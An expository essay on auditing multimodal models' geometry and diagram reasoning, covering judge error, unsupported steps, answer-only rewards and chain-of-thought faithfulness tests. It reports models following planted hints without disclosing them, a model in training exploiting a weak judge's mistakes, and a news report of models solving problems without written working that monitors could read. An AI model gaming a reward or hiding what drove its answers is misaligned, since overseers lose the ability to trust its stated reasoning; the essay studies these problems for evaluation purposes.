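The 15% for the best models may be mostly error by the judge, o4-mini. In a manual review, o4-mini judged 97.2% of steps correctly. The reference solutions average 6.5 steps, and a judge that wrongly rejected 2.8% of sound steps at random would find a fault in about 17% of flawless solutions of that length (1 − 0.972^6.5 ≈ 0.17). Some of o4-mini's actual errors will instead have been accepting bad steps. Judge error on this scale can't explain the 77% for GPT-4.1.

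Proofs, which make up 768 of the problems, also inflate the gap. The "answer" to a proof is the statement the problem gives to be proved, so even a worthless proof usually ends correctly. Fu and colleagues found faulty steps behind correct answers far more often in proofs and multiple-choice questions than in calculations without answer options. They conclude that models reason less carefully when they already have the answer. That may be true, but the proofs are different problems from the calculations and could be harder. A fairer test would ask the same problem both ways, once as "prove that A = B" and once as "find the ratio A/B". Zhao and colleagues already rewrite proofs this way so that a program can grade them.

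Two proofs by o3 illustrate what Fu and colleagues call shortcuts. In one, triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle with centre O, D and E are the feet of the altitudes from B and A, and a chord GH passes through D and E. The task is to prove that CG = CH. OC is perpendicular to GH, and proving this nearly solves the problem, because a perpendicular from the centre bisects a chord. But o3's proof includes an instruction to *draw* OC perpendicular to GH. The points O and C already fix that line, so the perpendicularity has to be proved, and proving it is the hardest part of the problem.

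The other proof is closer to being right. In the problem, a circle has centre O, the line BD touches it at D, and the lines BD and BC make equal angles with BO. The task is to prove that BC also touches the circle. The model sensibly reflected D across the line OB, since the reflected point is where BC touches the circle. But it called this point M, which the problem already uses for the point where OB crosses the circle, and then treated the two points as the same. The argument works if the reflected point is given a new letter.

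A single score for faulty steps gives both proofs a zero. Fu and colleagues do sort errors into types, but they put groundless assumptions under "logical reasoning error," along with invalid inferences and excessive skipping of steps.

### When a step is only missing

Skipped steps arguably don't belong in the same category as groundless assumptions. A solver who leaves out a step hasn't necessarily said anything false, and experts often leave steps out. If a solution to the inscribed-angle problem states OA = OB without adding that both are radii, any reader can supply the reason. No reader could do the same for AC = BC, because the problem doesn't imply it.

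The benchmark CRYSTAL mostly measures which steps models leave out. Barrios and Jin (2026), in *Beyond Final Answers*, built it from 6,372 questions about images, nearly half of them from MathVision. Each question has 11.6 reference steps on average. Four models drafted these steps, and a fifth model and a person checked them. A program pairs the tested model's steps with reference steps of similar meaning. *Precision* is the share of the model's steps that are paired, and *recall* is the share of reference steps that are paired.

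GPT-5 (2025) answered 58.0% of the questions correctly, with a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 47.9%. Precision was higher than recall for 19 of the 20 models. Barrios and Jin call this cherry-picking, which seems too harsh. GPT-5 wrote 5.3 steps per question, and each can match only one reference step, so it could hardly have covered much more than half of the reference steps. The precision and recall scores also combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show how many correct answers had gaps.

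High precision doesn't prove sound reasoning either, because the program compares the meanings of steps without checking whether they are true. A person who reviewed 100 pairs of steps rejected 16 of the 53 that the program had matched. Barrios and Jin had deliberately included many borderline pairs, so the usual rejection rate is probably lower.

An auditor can use a prover or a counterexample drawing to check whether a solution with a gap is incomplete or unsupported. If the missing part follows from the givens and the permitted features of the diagram, the solution is only incomplete.

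### Solving by coordinates

Some models avoid geometric theorems by placing the figure on axes and doing algebra, which Zhao and colleagues call "the analytic shortcut". In their example, angle ACB is a right angle, D is the midpoint of AC, and a line through D meets AB at E and the extension of BC at F. The task is to find BC, given that angle F is 30°, ED = 2, DF = 6 and EB = 2√7. The reference solution adds a line through D parallel to AB. Qwen2.5-VL (2025) instead put C at the origin, F on the x-axis and A on the y-axis, which Zhao and colleagues present as needlessly complex.

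But those axes lead to a short, valid solution. Triangle DCF has a right angle at C, so CD = 3 and CF = 3√3. That puts D at (0, 3), F at (3√3, 0) and A at (0, 6). Extending FD 2 units past D gives E at (−√3, 4). The line through A and E meets the x-axis at (−3√3, 0), which must be B, so BC = 3√3, as in the reference solution. Every coordinate comes from the givens, and this solution doesn't need the length of EB.

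Fu and colleagues report that o3 and o4-mini often use coordinates when a problem calls for an added line. Such a solution contains no unsupported step, so the judge in GeoLaux accepted a ten-step coordinate solution by o3 in full. It counts as a shortcut only if the test is meant to measure the skill of adding helpful lines, which it bypasses.

Coordinates become a problem when they add information that isn't in the givens. A solver may choose the origin and the direction of one axis freely, because moving or turning a figure changes none of its lengths or angles. Everything else must follow from the givens or remain an unknown, so a solver can't rely on coordinates measured from the image. If a problem states only that triangle ABC has an area of 24, placing B at (0, 0), C at (8, 0) and A at (4, 6) gives the right area but also makes AB equal to AC. All the algebra that follows may be correct,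 so an auditor has to look hardest at the step that assigns the coordinates.

It is unclear how widespread the habit is. Zhao and colleagues infer the habit partly from models doing better on senior school geometry, where coordinates are a standard method, than on junior school geometry. But on their curriculum problems, only 10 of 21 models did better at the senior level. The three models with the best overall scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash (all 2025), did better on the junior problems.

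### Restating accuracy

Once an audit has found how many correct answers contain an unsupported step, the tester can report *supported accuracy*:

supported accuracy = final-answer accuracy × (1 − share of correct answers with an unsupported step).

Suppose a model answers 60% of problems correctly, and 20% of those correct answers rest on an unsupported step. Its supported accuracy, the share of all problems it answers correctly without an unsupported step, is 0.60 × 0.80 = 48%.

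Requiring every step to be right, as well as the answer, can change which model scores best. In GeoLaux, which counts every kind of fault, o4-mini beats Gemini 2.5 Pro by 1.6 points on answers alone but trails it by 4.9 points under the stricter requirement.

The formula needs a random sample of the model's correct answers. The 24.2% accuracy of Yue and Qu's solver shouldn't be multiplied by the 6% from their audit, because they picked one solution per problem. Sample size matters too. If an auditor checks 100 correct answers and finds 20 unsupported, the true unsupported share could plausibly be from 13% to 29%, which puts supported accuracy between 43% and 52%.

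An imperfect judge shifts the result further. Suppose the judge rejects 10% of sound solutions and accepts 10% of unsound ones. If u is the true share of unsound solutions, the judge rejects 0.9u + 0.1(1 − u) of all solutions. A rejection rate of 20% then means that u is only 12.5%, and supported accuracy is 52.5%, not 48%. The tester should therefore publish the judge's error rates and the convention for reading figures along with the score.

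### What training on final answers does

Yue and Qu point out that a reward based only on the final answer is the same for a valid derivation, a lucky guess, a copied value and two errors that cancel out. In their trial on a version of Qwen2.5-7B, this reward barely changed accuracy on easier problems, which was 55.7% with it and between 54.7% and 55.4% in comparable runs without it.

The audited solver was trained in a related way, by imitating 4,901 solutions that had reached the correct answer, whether or not their steps were supported. If those solutions contained unsupported steps nearly as often as the audited ones, the training taught the solver to write more of them.

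Barrios and Jin give more direct evidence. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B (2025), rewarding it for correct answers but not for its steps. Its accuracy on CRYSTAL rose from 39.9% to 44.3%, but its steps matched the references less well, with precision falling from 89.8% to 80.3% and recall from 34.7% to 30.8%. The size of the effect may not carry over to other models, because this was one small model and its training run later broke down numerically.

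Answer-only rewards may do little to improve perception either. In *Perception-R1*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) used such rewards to train Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) on Geometry3K, then compared how the trained and untrained versions read the images in 50 problems. The versions differed on only six problems, which split four to two, and Xiao and colleagues conclude that perception did not significantly improve. But with so few differences, all six would have had to favor the same version for the result to be significant, so the test could easily have missed a real gain.

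They also show how a misreading can survive training. The untrained model based a solution on a right triangle that isn't in the figure and still reached the correct answer. The trained version referred to a segment that doesn't exist and also got the answer right. A reward based only on the final answer reinforces both solutions.

### Rewarding the steps and changing the problems

One remedy is to pay for the steps as well. Barrios and Jin's alternative reward depends on F, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall:

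- a correct answer earns 0.65 + 0.35F;
- a wrong answer earns 0.3 × 0.35F.

Training began with answers alone and then added this reward, moving from problems with few reference steps to problems with many. Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 47.5% accuracy, 96.3% precision and 49.3% recall, better on all three than with the answer-only reward. But a correct guess with no matching steps still earns 0.65, while a wrong answer with perfect steps earns at most 0.105. Steps are also rewarded for resembling the reference steps, which is not quite the same as being justified.

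Xiao and colleagues instead reward perception. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve problems from Geometry3K, kept the 1,442 with correct answers, and used a language model to extract the visual facts from each solution, such as "GE = 10" or "GE is perpendicular to DF". By their own check, 96% of these facts were accurate. During training, another language model checks which of the listed facts appear in each response, and the reward rises with the share that do.

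The table shows final-answer accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The third row is the same as the last except that it leaves out the perception reward. It keeps a penalty for repetitive text, which the plain answer-only run lacks.

| Training | MathVista | MathVerse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 47.4% |
| Answer-only reward | 73.3% | 51.3% |
| Full method without the perception reward | 73.6% | 53.0% |
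| Full method | 74.2% | 54.3% |

So the perception reward itself added 0.6 points on MathVista and 1.3 on MathVerse. Its effect on perception looks larger. On the same 50 problems as before, the trained and untrained models now differed on 12, and the trained model was better on 10 of those. The method also needs a capable judge. When a 7-billion-parameter judge counted the facts, MathVerse accuracy fell to 46.1%, below the untrained model's score, apparently because the model in training had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes.

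This reward targets perception errors, but it could make unsupported steps worse. The facts it rewards come from solutions selected for their answers, and they were checked for accuracy but not for whether the problem supports them. If Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that two lines were perpendicular because they looked perpendicular, and they were, the reward will teach the new model to write the same. The reward also doesn't penalize claims that aren't on the list of facts. Keeping only facts that the text, the marks or the convention support would fix the first problem.

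Another approach changes the training problems. Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Multimodal Geometry Datasets from Scratch*, generated about 18,000 problems and deleted from the text whatever a solver can get from the figure, including relative positions, intersections and equalities shown by marks. They rewrote the solutions to match, so that steps cite the figure when they rely on it. A model that ignores the figures should then lose reward on many of these problems. The set is also hard. GPT-5 scored 42.2% on a small test version, compared with 79.0% on Geometry3K. Lin and colleagues report that models trained on the data improve on several public benchmarks. Models also learn from the data to write code that redraws each figure, so the shorter texts may not account for all the gains.

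Removing the text does not discourage a model from measuring the figure, because Lin and colleagues draw their figures to scale. Figures that are not to scale already pass the diagram check in *MIRROR*, and training on them would reward a model for deducing a value but not for measuring it.

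## Does a model's written solution show which features it used?

Suppose a model estimates from the drawing in the circle problem that angle ACB is about 50°. It then writes that an inscribed angle is half the central angle on the same arc, and that half of 100° is 50°. A step-by-step check would pass this solution because every line is valid, even though the theorem didn't produce the answer. Given the same problem with angle AOB drawn at 64°, the model may answer 32° and write an equally fluent argument for that.

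A solution can also contain a perception error that doesn't affect its answer. When C is far round the major arc, the centre O is outside triangle ABC. A model might write that O is inside the triangle and then apply the theorem without using this claim.

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written solution describes what led the model to its answer. It is separate from validity. The solution in the first example is valid but not faithful. A solution containing the line "AC and BC look equal, so I will treat the triangle as isosceles" may be faithful, even though the step is unsupported.

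Models can increasingly solve maths problems without writing out their working. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute found in December 2026 that GPT-6 Astra could solve, with no written working, problems that take strong competition students about 40 minutes, while earlier models could do so only for problems that take about 6 minutes. Most school geometry problems take much less than 40 minutes, so a current model could reach an answer before it starts writing its solution.

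### Planting a misleading cue

To find out what solutions leave out, a tester can add a cue that the solver shouldn't use and that points to one particular wrong answer, then see whether the model's answer changes. For example, the off-scale circle problem could be a multiple-choice question with angle AOB drawn at 64° but labelled 100°, and 32° among the options. The tester keeps only the problems that the model gets right without the cue. If the model switches to 32° when the cue is present, the tester checks whether its solution mentions how large the angle looks.

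In an invented example, a tester runs 200 such problems, and the cue changes the answer on 60 of them. Of those 60 solutions, 15 mention the cue, so the disclosure rate is 15/60 = 25%. The other 45 omit the feature that changed their answer. With only 60 changed answers, the true disclosure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 16% to 37%.

Mentions of the cue in the 140 other solutions don't count as disclosures, because those answers didn't follow it. For example, a model may write "the angle looks like 64°, but the label says 100°" and then use the label. The tester should also allow for answers that would have moved without the cue. If the model picks 32° on 6 of the 200 problems when it is given the to-scale figure a second time, the cue probably accounts for about 54 of the 60 moves.

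The two versions differ only in the cue, so the cue must cause any extra wrong answers. Reading the solutions can't establish cause this way. But the result applies only to the planted cue and doesn't show what the model relied on in an ordinary, unaltered figure.

### Cues in words and cues in images

The early tests used only text. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a suggested answer in the prompt could change a model's answer without appearing in its reasoning. Another of their tests used worked examples in which the correct option always came first. In 2025, James Chua and Owain Evans found that models trained with reinforcement learning to reason acknowledged hints more often than other models did. But Yanda Chen and colleagues found that reasoning models still sometimes followed hints without mentioning them.

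Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, extended the test to images. They used 100 questions about which of two boxed objects in a photograph was closer to the camera. Cues in the text included a hint and asterisks around an option, while cues in the image included a written hint and a thicker box around one object. For each model, they selected the questions that the model answered correctly when the cue favoured the right answer and incorrectly when the cue favoured the wrong one. GPT-4.1 then sorted the solutions into those that relied on the cue, those that mentioned it but discarded it, and those that never mentioned it.

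Models trained by reinforcement learning, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini (both 2025), disclosed cues far more often than the other models, whose rates were close to zero. They still disclosed image cues less often than text cues, and hardly ever disclosed the thicker box. OpenAI shows users only a summary of o4-mini's reasoning, so the full reasoning may have disclosed some cues that the summary left out.

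Balasubramanian and colleagues suspect that models disclose a cue when relying on it seems reasonable. All the models acknowledged using the background to classify birds as water birds or land birds. When classifying celebrities' hair as blond or not, many mentioned gender, but none acknowledged using it. If they are right, a model that judges an angle by eye would tend to leave this out of its geometry solution, because textbooks and exam directions often forbid it.

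Sánchez Villegas, Lewis-Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Dynamics and the Limits of Monitoring Modality Reliance in Vision-Language Models*, came closer to geometry. They took the MathVerse problems that put the whole question inside the image and typed a misleading hint as the only other content, such as a remark that a Stanford professor had indicated option B. They ran each problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The effect of a hint is the difference between two rates:

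effect = (rate of choosing the hinted answer with the hint) − (rate of choosing it without the hint).

All but one type of hint consistently shifted answers. The exception was a subtle line of debugging output that listed B as the rewarded answer, but it had an effect when Sánchez Villegas and colleagues put it in the image instead of the text.

They then had a second model read the solutions in two tasks. In one, they told it that a hint might have been present and asked whether the hint had influenced the reasoning. In the other, they asked only whether the solver had relied mainly on the text or the image. For Qwen3-VL-Thinking (2025), which its developers trained to reason at length, the second model did well when told about a possible hint. Otherwise, it often mistook hint-driven reasoning for genuine reading of the figure. The older Qwen2.5-VL (2025) mentioned hints less, but its shorter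 solutions contradicted the figure more visibly, which revealed the hints' influence. Auditing ordinary geometry solutions is like the harder task, because nobody has told the auditor which accidental feature to look for.

Whether a model discloses a misleading cue also does not always match whether it resists the cue. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) asked models for the colour of a particular polygon in a drawn scene, such as the one with eight sides. They added a cue for a wrong colour as marks on the image, as a sentence, or as both. For each model, the table covers only the scenes it answered correctly without a cue.

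| Model | Misleading cue | Scenes | Followed the cue | Followed it and mentioned no cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Image | 50 | 44 | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025) | Image and text | 50 | 49 | 6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Image | 48 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3.5-9B (2026) | Image and text | 48 | 24 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna (2026) | Image and text | 34 | 12 | 6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (2026) | Image and text | 36 | 15 | 2 |
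| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (2026) | Image and text | 42 | 20 | 0 |

Adding the sentence made Qwen2.5-VL-7B much more likely to mention cues and slightly more likely to follow them. Many of those mentions were of the sentence alone. Of its 49 wrong answers when both cues were present, only 8 mentioned the marks in the image. A tester who counts a mention of either cue would miss this.

Asking for disclosure didn't help much either. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL-7B to give its visual evidence and acknowledge any cues, its silent errors on 40 matched scenes fell from 6 to 0, but it still followed the cue on 39 of them. With the same instruction, it followed the cue on 95.4% of 65 photographs with recoloured objects, up from 83.1%.

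The 2026 models in the table are not their makers' strongest, and the samples are small. The cues also differ from accidental features of a geometry figure, because a mark that endorses "red" suggests an answer, while two sides that look equal suggest a premise. The thicker box is the closest equivalent to such a feature in these studies, and it was among the cues that models disclosed least.

### Removing a feature, or changing the solution

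A tester can also remove a feature from the original image. In *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models*, Menzat, Süss and colleagues (2026) removed one object from each of several thousand photographs. They measured how much the removal changed the probabilities eight open models gave to the possible answers, and checked whether the models' explanations mentioned the object. Faithful explanations should mention an object more often when removing it changes the probabilities more.

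Models were more likely to mention an object in their explanations when removing it had a larger effect, but the relationship was weak. For explanations written before the answer, the average correlation between the size of the effect and whether the model mentioned the object was 0.20 on one set of questions and 0.13 on another. For explanations written after the answer, it was 0.30 and 0.26. Models sometimes left out objects whose removal had a large effect and mentioned objects whose removal had almost none.

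The gap between the two kinds of explanation may partly be noise. Menzat and colleagues also ran 500 photographs through the editing program without removing anything. When Qwen3.5-9B reasoned before answering, these edits changed 8.0% of its answers, while removing an object changed 13.8%. When the model answered first, the figures were 3.6% and 9.4%. Changes unrelated to the object will weaken the correlation even if the explanations are faithful.

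A tester could erase the hash marks that show two segments in a geometry diagram are equal. If the problem then has no fixed answer, but the model still gives its original answer and proof, it didn't need the marks cited in the proof to produce that answer. It may have relied on how long the segments look.

Other experiments change the written reasoning instead of the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues cut solutions short at different points and made the model answer immediately. The 18 models they studied, all from 2025 or earlier, often favoured their eventual answer before writing anything or within the first few steps. Yet on MathVerse, the Qwen3-VL models trained to reason became steadily more accurate as they were given more of their own written reasoning, so it evidently contributed to their answers. It made little difference to the accuracy of the ordinary versions.

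That doesn't mean the stated reasons did the work. Rahimiakbar and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B 50 photographs with misleading cues and supplied the beginning of its reply:

- With the reasoning it had written under the influence of the cues, it got 3 right.
- With the reasoning it had written when there were no cues, it got 30 right.
- With only the answer it had given when there were no cues, it got 38 right.
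- With the reasoning from the run without cues but the answer edited out, it got 1 right.

A bare answer helped more than a full explanation, and the explanation barely helped without the answer. The edited explanations were mostly generic remarks about strategy, so a detailed geometry proof might help more. But if replacing a proof changes a model's answer, the tester still has to rule out that the model copied a number from the proof instead of following its argument.

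### Evidence from inside the model

Researchers with access to a model's internal activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, can look there for information that the written solution omits. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict one fact from those activations.

Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026), in *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, probed Qwen3-VL-8B (2025) while it answered questions about drawings of five lettered nodes joined by arrows. When they asked which way the arrow between A and B pointed, the model was right 53.9% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. But probes recovered the direction from its activations at above-chance rates. For most features, the signal rose sharply at the words in the question that named the node or arrow. Vo and colleagues found a similar gap with their altered animal pictures.

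Probes can also rely on shortcuts. In a pilot by Yoshida and colleagues, some probes scored almost perfectly by detecting a colour in one patch of the image, without locating the node in question. The researchers fixed this by adding training diagrams without the node, so that a probe had to detect whether it was present.

Even a good probe shows only that the information is available. To find out whether the model used it, Yoshida and colleagues replaced the activations at the positions where probes succeeded with an average activation, then did the same at an equal number of random positions. For the shape of a node, the targeted replacement lowered accuracy by up to 55.7 percentage points more than the random one, so the model's answers depended on those positions. For the direction of an arrow, the difference was never more than 2 points. The model may still use the direction signal,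 because its accuracy was already so close to chance that it had little room to fall.

Likewise, in geometry, a probe that detects "AC = BC" in a model's activations wouldn't show that the model assumed it. If disrupting those activations changed the answer, that would be much better evidence, provided the disruption left the model's other information about the figure intact.

Another internal record is the model's attention weights, which determine how much each part of the input contributes to the next set of activations at each layer. *CVIF* describes a case where Qwen3-VL-32B (2025) must say which line meets BD at E. In early layers, some attention goes to point C, which is on the correct line, but in deeper layers it shifts to the wrong line, AF. In another case, the model must identify the angle that a 43° label refers to. Attention in late layers is concentrated on the letter B and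 nearby symbols, with little on one of the edges that define the angle.

These cases are suggestive, but the model may get information about a point from an early layer and carry it forward without attending to the point again. *CVIF* therefore also intervenes by moving attention, at selected layers, from the text to the parts of the image around the figure's vertices. This raised the model's score for describing PGPS9K diagrams from 77.9 to 85.6. The score combines how many of the model's stated relations are correct with how many of the true relations it states. Part of the gain comes from writing an ordinary description before the formal one, which alone raised the score to 79.5.

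The remaining 6 points are evidence that changing attention changes what the model reports about a figure. They don't show that misplaced attention alone caused the original errors, because a separate detector also helped the model by locating the vertices. The experiment tests descriptions of diagrams rather than proofs, and a model could describe a figure perfectly and still write a solution that leaves out how it got the answer.

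### Solutions that draw or measure

In a *visual chain of thought*, a model adds lines to the figure partway through its solution, takes the new figure as input, and continues. This shows more of the process, but the answer may not depend on the drawing, just as it may not depend on every sentence in a written solution.

Dong, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Generation and Accuracy* on 600 geometry problems that call for extra lines. Each system worked from the original figure, the figure with lines it added itself, or a correct figure with the lines already drawn. The table shows final-answer accuracy.

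| System | Original figure | Own lines | Correct lines supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 with an image editor (2026) | 69.8% | 71.6% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B with an image editor (2025) | 43.0% | 36.0% | 46.0% |
| SenseNova-U1-8B (2026) | 43.8% | 37.3% | 50.8% |

Supplying a correct drawing helped all three systems, so they can benefit from extra lines. The two smaller systems did worse with their own drawings than with none. GPT-5.4 solved about 11 more of the 600 problems when it drew its own, a difference that could easily be chance. These results are averages, so they can't show whether a drawing mattered in any particular solution.

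Dong and colleagues also had solutions rated for how well the drawing followed its instruction and how much the later text used the drawing. Among the correct answers of CodePlot-CoT-32B (2026), which draws by writing code, the drawings scored 57.7 out of 100 and the text's use of them scored 91.5. The text apparently kept referring to the new lines even when the drawing was poor. One explanation is that the model reasoned from the construction it had planned in words, not from the picture. A tester could check this by substituting a drawing with the new line in the wrong place. If the rest of the solution stays the same, the model wasn't relying on the picture.

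The code a model writes doesn't by itself show which features the model used. Dong and colleagues cite a study of a system called GeoMathCode, in which removing the code-writing stage left the answers and written reasoning about as good as before.

Measuring tools, such as the GeoGebra software that Hu and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash, leave a more useful record. The log records each measurement the model requested, the value returned, and the time. If the log contains a reading of 50° for angle ACB and the solution cites only the inscribed-angle theorem, an auditor knows the model had the answer before it wrote the proof.

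The log still doesn't prove that the reading produced the answer, because the model may have deduced 50° and measured to check. The tester can test this by making the tool return a false value, say 57°. If the answer changes to 57°, the model was relying on the measurement. If it stays at 50°, the model either reached the answer another way or rejected the reading because it conflicted with the theorem.

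A log with no measurements doesn't rule out that the model estimated from the drawing. GPT-5.5 (2026) can judge a drawn angle without using a tool, and the log doesn't record such estimates.

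## Does the distinction carry over to charts, graphs and logic diagrams?

Geometry figures and bar charts both have accidental features, but which features are accidental differs between them. A model that estimates the height of a bar is using the chart as intended, while estimating an angle from a geometry figure is usually a shortcut.

The table gives the usual conventions for four other kinds of diagram. An *Euler diagram* represents sets as circles, and a *network drawing* represents things as nodes joined by lines or arrows. A legend can override these conventions, for example by giving each colour a meaning.

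| Diagram | Features that carry meaning | Features that usually don't |
|---|---|---|
| Euler diagram | Which circles overlap, contain each other or stay apart | Size and colour of the circles |
| Network drawing | Which nodes are connected, and which way the arrows point | Positions of the nodes, lengths and crossings of the lines |
| Bar chart | Length of each bar, read against the axis | Width of the bars |
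| Plotted function | Position of the curve, read against the axes | Thickness of the curve |

### Diagrams as notations

De Toffoli (2022), in *What are mathematical diagrams?*, treats diagrams as parts of notations, like numerals and formulas. In any notation, only some visible features carry mathematical content, and De Toffoli calls these *constitutive*. Other features are *enabling*, such as the type size of a formula, which affects whether people can read it but not what it means.

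The same feature can be constitutive in one notation and not in another. Colour adds nothing to an ordinary diagram for Pythagoras' theorem, but it is constitutive in Oliver Byrne's 1847 edition of Euclid, which uses colours to identify parts of the figures. The point where two lines cross has meaning in Euclid's diagrams but not in a commutative diagram, where arrows between letters stand for mappings.

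In *Who's Afraid of Mathematical Diagrams?*, De Toffoli (2023) counts a drawing as a diagram only if people can reliably identify and reproduce its constitutive features and work with it according to definite rules. Otherwise, it is an illustration. The paper compares two pictures of a Möbius band, the surface made by giving a strip of paper a half twist and joining its ends. One is a sketch of the twisted strip. The other is a rectangle with arrows pointing in opposite directions on its left and right sides, which show that those sides are glued together so that the arrows match.

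Most people can't work out from the sketch what happens when the band is cut along its middle. With the rectangle, they can cut it in half lengthwise, flip one piece over and glue the original arrows together. The result is a longer rectangle whose remaining ends have arrows pointing the same way, which represents a cylinder. A real paper band would give a twisted cylinder, but the argument doesn't show the twist because the notation doesn't record how a surface sits in space.

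A feature can be constitutive in a notation without being a permitted premise. In an Euler diagram, for example, separate circles always mean that the sets share no members, but whether a solver may use that fact depends on why the circles are separate.

### Free rides and over-specific drawings

A set diagram can guarantee facts beyond those used to draw it. *Evaluating Free Rides and Observational Advantages in Set Visualizations* (Blake, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021) gives an example about travellers. Everyone who visited Oman visited Denmark, and everyone who visited Denmark visited Germany. Drawing these facts puts the Oman circle inside the Denmark circle and the Denmark circle inside the Germany circle. The Oman circle is then inside the Germany circle, so the drawing also shows, without a separate deduction, that everyone who visited Oman visited Germany.

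Barwise and Shimojima (1995), in *Surrogate reasoning*, called such a conclusion a *free ride*. Blake and colleagues tested whether free rides help people, using data from 404 participants who answered questions from text alone or from text with a diagram. Adding Euler diagrams significantly improved performance, but adding Venn diagrams, which mark empty regions by shading, did not always help.

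A drawing can also force a choice that the premises leave open. Shimojima, in *Semantic Properties of Diagrams and Their Cognitive Potentials* (2015), discusses this as *over-specificity*. Consider this syllogism:

- All B are A.
- No B are C.
- Therefore, no C are A.

To draw the premises, we put circle B inside circle A and keep circle C away from B. We also have to decide where C goes in relation to A. If we put it outside A, the drawing shows the proposed conclusion, that no C are A, but the premises don't imply this. Let B be the squares and A the rectangles. The table shows three choices of C that make both premises true.

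| C | Where circle C goes | Is "no C are A" true? |
|---|---|---|
| Triangles | Outside A | Yes |
| Shapes whose sides are not all equal | Partly inside A, but outside B | No |
| Rectangles whose sides are not all equal | Inside A, but outside B | No |

The conclusion doesn't follow, because it fails in two of the three drawings. Miller's system applies the same test to geometry, where a feature must appear in every possible case. Sato, Wajima and Ueda, in *Strategy analysis of non-consequence inference with Euler diagrams*, hypothesise that people also recognise such invalid inferences by going through the possible diagrams. If an exam instead asked what is true "according to the diagram" and printed C outside A, the solver could use C's position as a premise.

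John Venn objected that Euler's circles show how classes are actually related, when we may only partly know. In a Venn diagram, the circles always overlap in every possible way, so overlap alone doesn't show whether classes share members. For the syllogism above, we shade the part of B outside A and the part of B inside C to mark them as empty. The region inside A and C but outside B stays blank, which leaves open whether it has any members.

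Over-specificity is easy to expose by drawing the diagram another way, but sometimes there is no other way to draw it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a limit on Euler diagrams that follows from Helly's theorem. If every three of four circles share a region, all four must share a point. Sets don't have to obey this rule. Suppose four people each belong to three of four clubs, and each person is missing from a different club. Every three clubs then have a member in common, but nobody belongs to all four. Anyone who draws these clubs as circles, with a shared region for every three, will also create a region for people who belong to all four.

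Redrawing the circles can't reveal this mistake because every version contains the false overlap. A tester has to check the conclusion against the clubs themselves or use a notation without this limit.

### Syllogisms with diagrams

*Do Diagrams Help Large Language Models Reason?* (Ando and Mineshima, 2026) tested two models from 2024 on 285 syllogisms, including the one about A, B and C. The models had to say whether each conclusion followed from the premises, contradicted them or did neither. They always received the text. In some conditions they also received an Euler diagram, a line-segment diagram or logical notation for each premise.

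Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 84.6% of the problems correctly from the text alone and 84.2% with Euler diagrams. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.0%. Both models did worst when the correct answer was "neither". On those problems, Claude's accuracy fell from 63.2% without diagrams to 56.8% with Euler diagrams, and GPT-4o-mini's fell from 25.3% to 20.0%.

Each image showed only one premise. For the syllogism above, one image showed B inside A and another showed B apart from C. No image showed C outside A, so the models couldn't have read the false conclusion directly from an over-specific drawing.

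A model can still get this problem wrong by reversing "all B are A" into "all A are B". The Euler diagram should make this mistake less likely, because it shows part of A outside B. Yet Claude's accuracy on problems where this reversal is tempting fell from 84.2% to 73.7% with Euler diagrams. These percentages imply only 19 such problems, so Claude got 14 right instead of 16, a difference that could easily be chance.

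These models gained little from the diagrams, but the results don't show whether they misread the diagrams or ignored them. An earlier study using the same task found that Euler diagrams could help. Ando and Mineshima suggest that the findings differ because the studies tested different models. If so, results from 2024 models are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Reading arrows, or guessing them

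In a network drawing, a model can guess a connection from the labels or the layout without following the line. Hou, Giledereli and colleagues (2024), in *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?*, tested nine models on simple computer-generated diagrams. GPT-4o correctly identified which item was present 99.2% of the time when the items were words, but which pair was connected only 76.6% of the time. The nine models averaged 58.9% on connections, where random guessing would score 25%.

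When Hou and colleagues connected only items with related meanings, the average rose to 70.9%. The arrows were no easier to see, so the models probably used the words' meanings as a clue. Accuracy at counting connections rose only from 52.6% to 53.3%, perhaps because knowing that two things are related helps less with counting.

Hou and colleagues also removed the arrows from a food web, a diagram of which animals eat which, and then replaced them with random ones. GPT-4o gave the same answers each time. The result is striking, but it comes from one diagram and two questions. Their test suite also includes questions such as "Which is not the predator of Krill?", which could be about the real animals or the drawing. A fair test would include an instruction to follow the arrows even where they contradict biology.

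Terashita, Tozaki and colleagues (2025), in *Can Visual Encoder Learn to See Arrows?*, removed clues from both words and positions by drawing random networks of up to eight lettered nodes, with layouts that gave no hint of the arrows' directions. They tested CLIP, an image-processing component used in many multimodal models. Using the output of CLIP's larger version, a simple classifier could identify which letters were present 99.9% of the time, but the direction of an arrow only 50.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. After the researchers trained CLIP to match such drawings with lists of the arrows in them, the classifier got the direction right 86.0% of the time.

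They also used each drawing to search for other drawings of the same network, which is close to the redrawing test for geometry. The original component scored 0.131 and the trained one 0.996, where 1 means that all the matches come first. The original mostly found drawings with similar letters and layouts, so it was matching accidental features.

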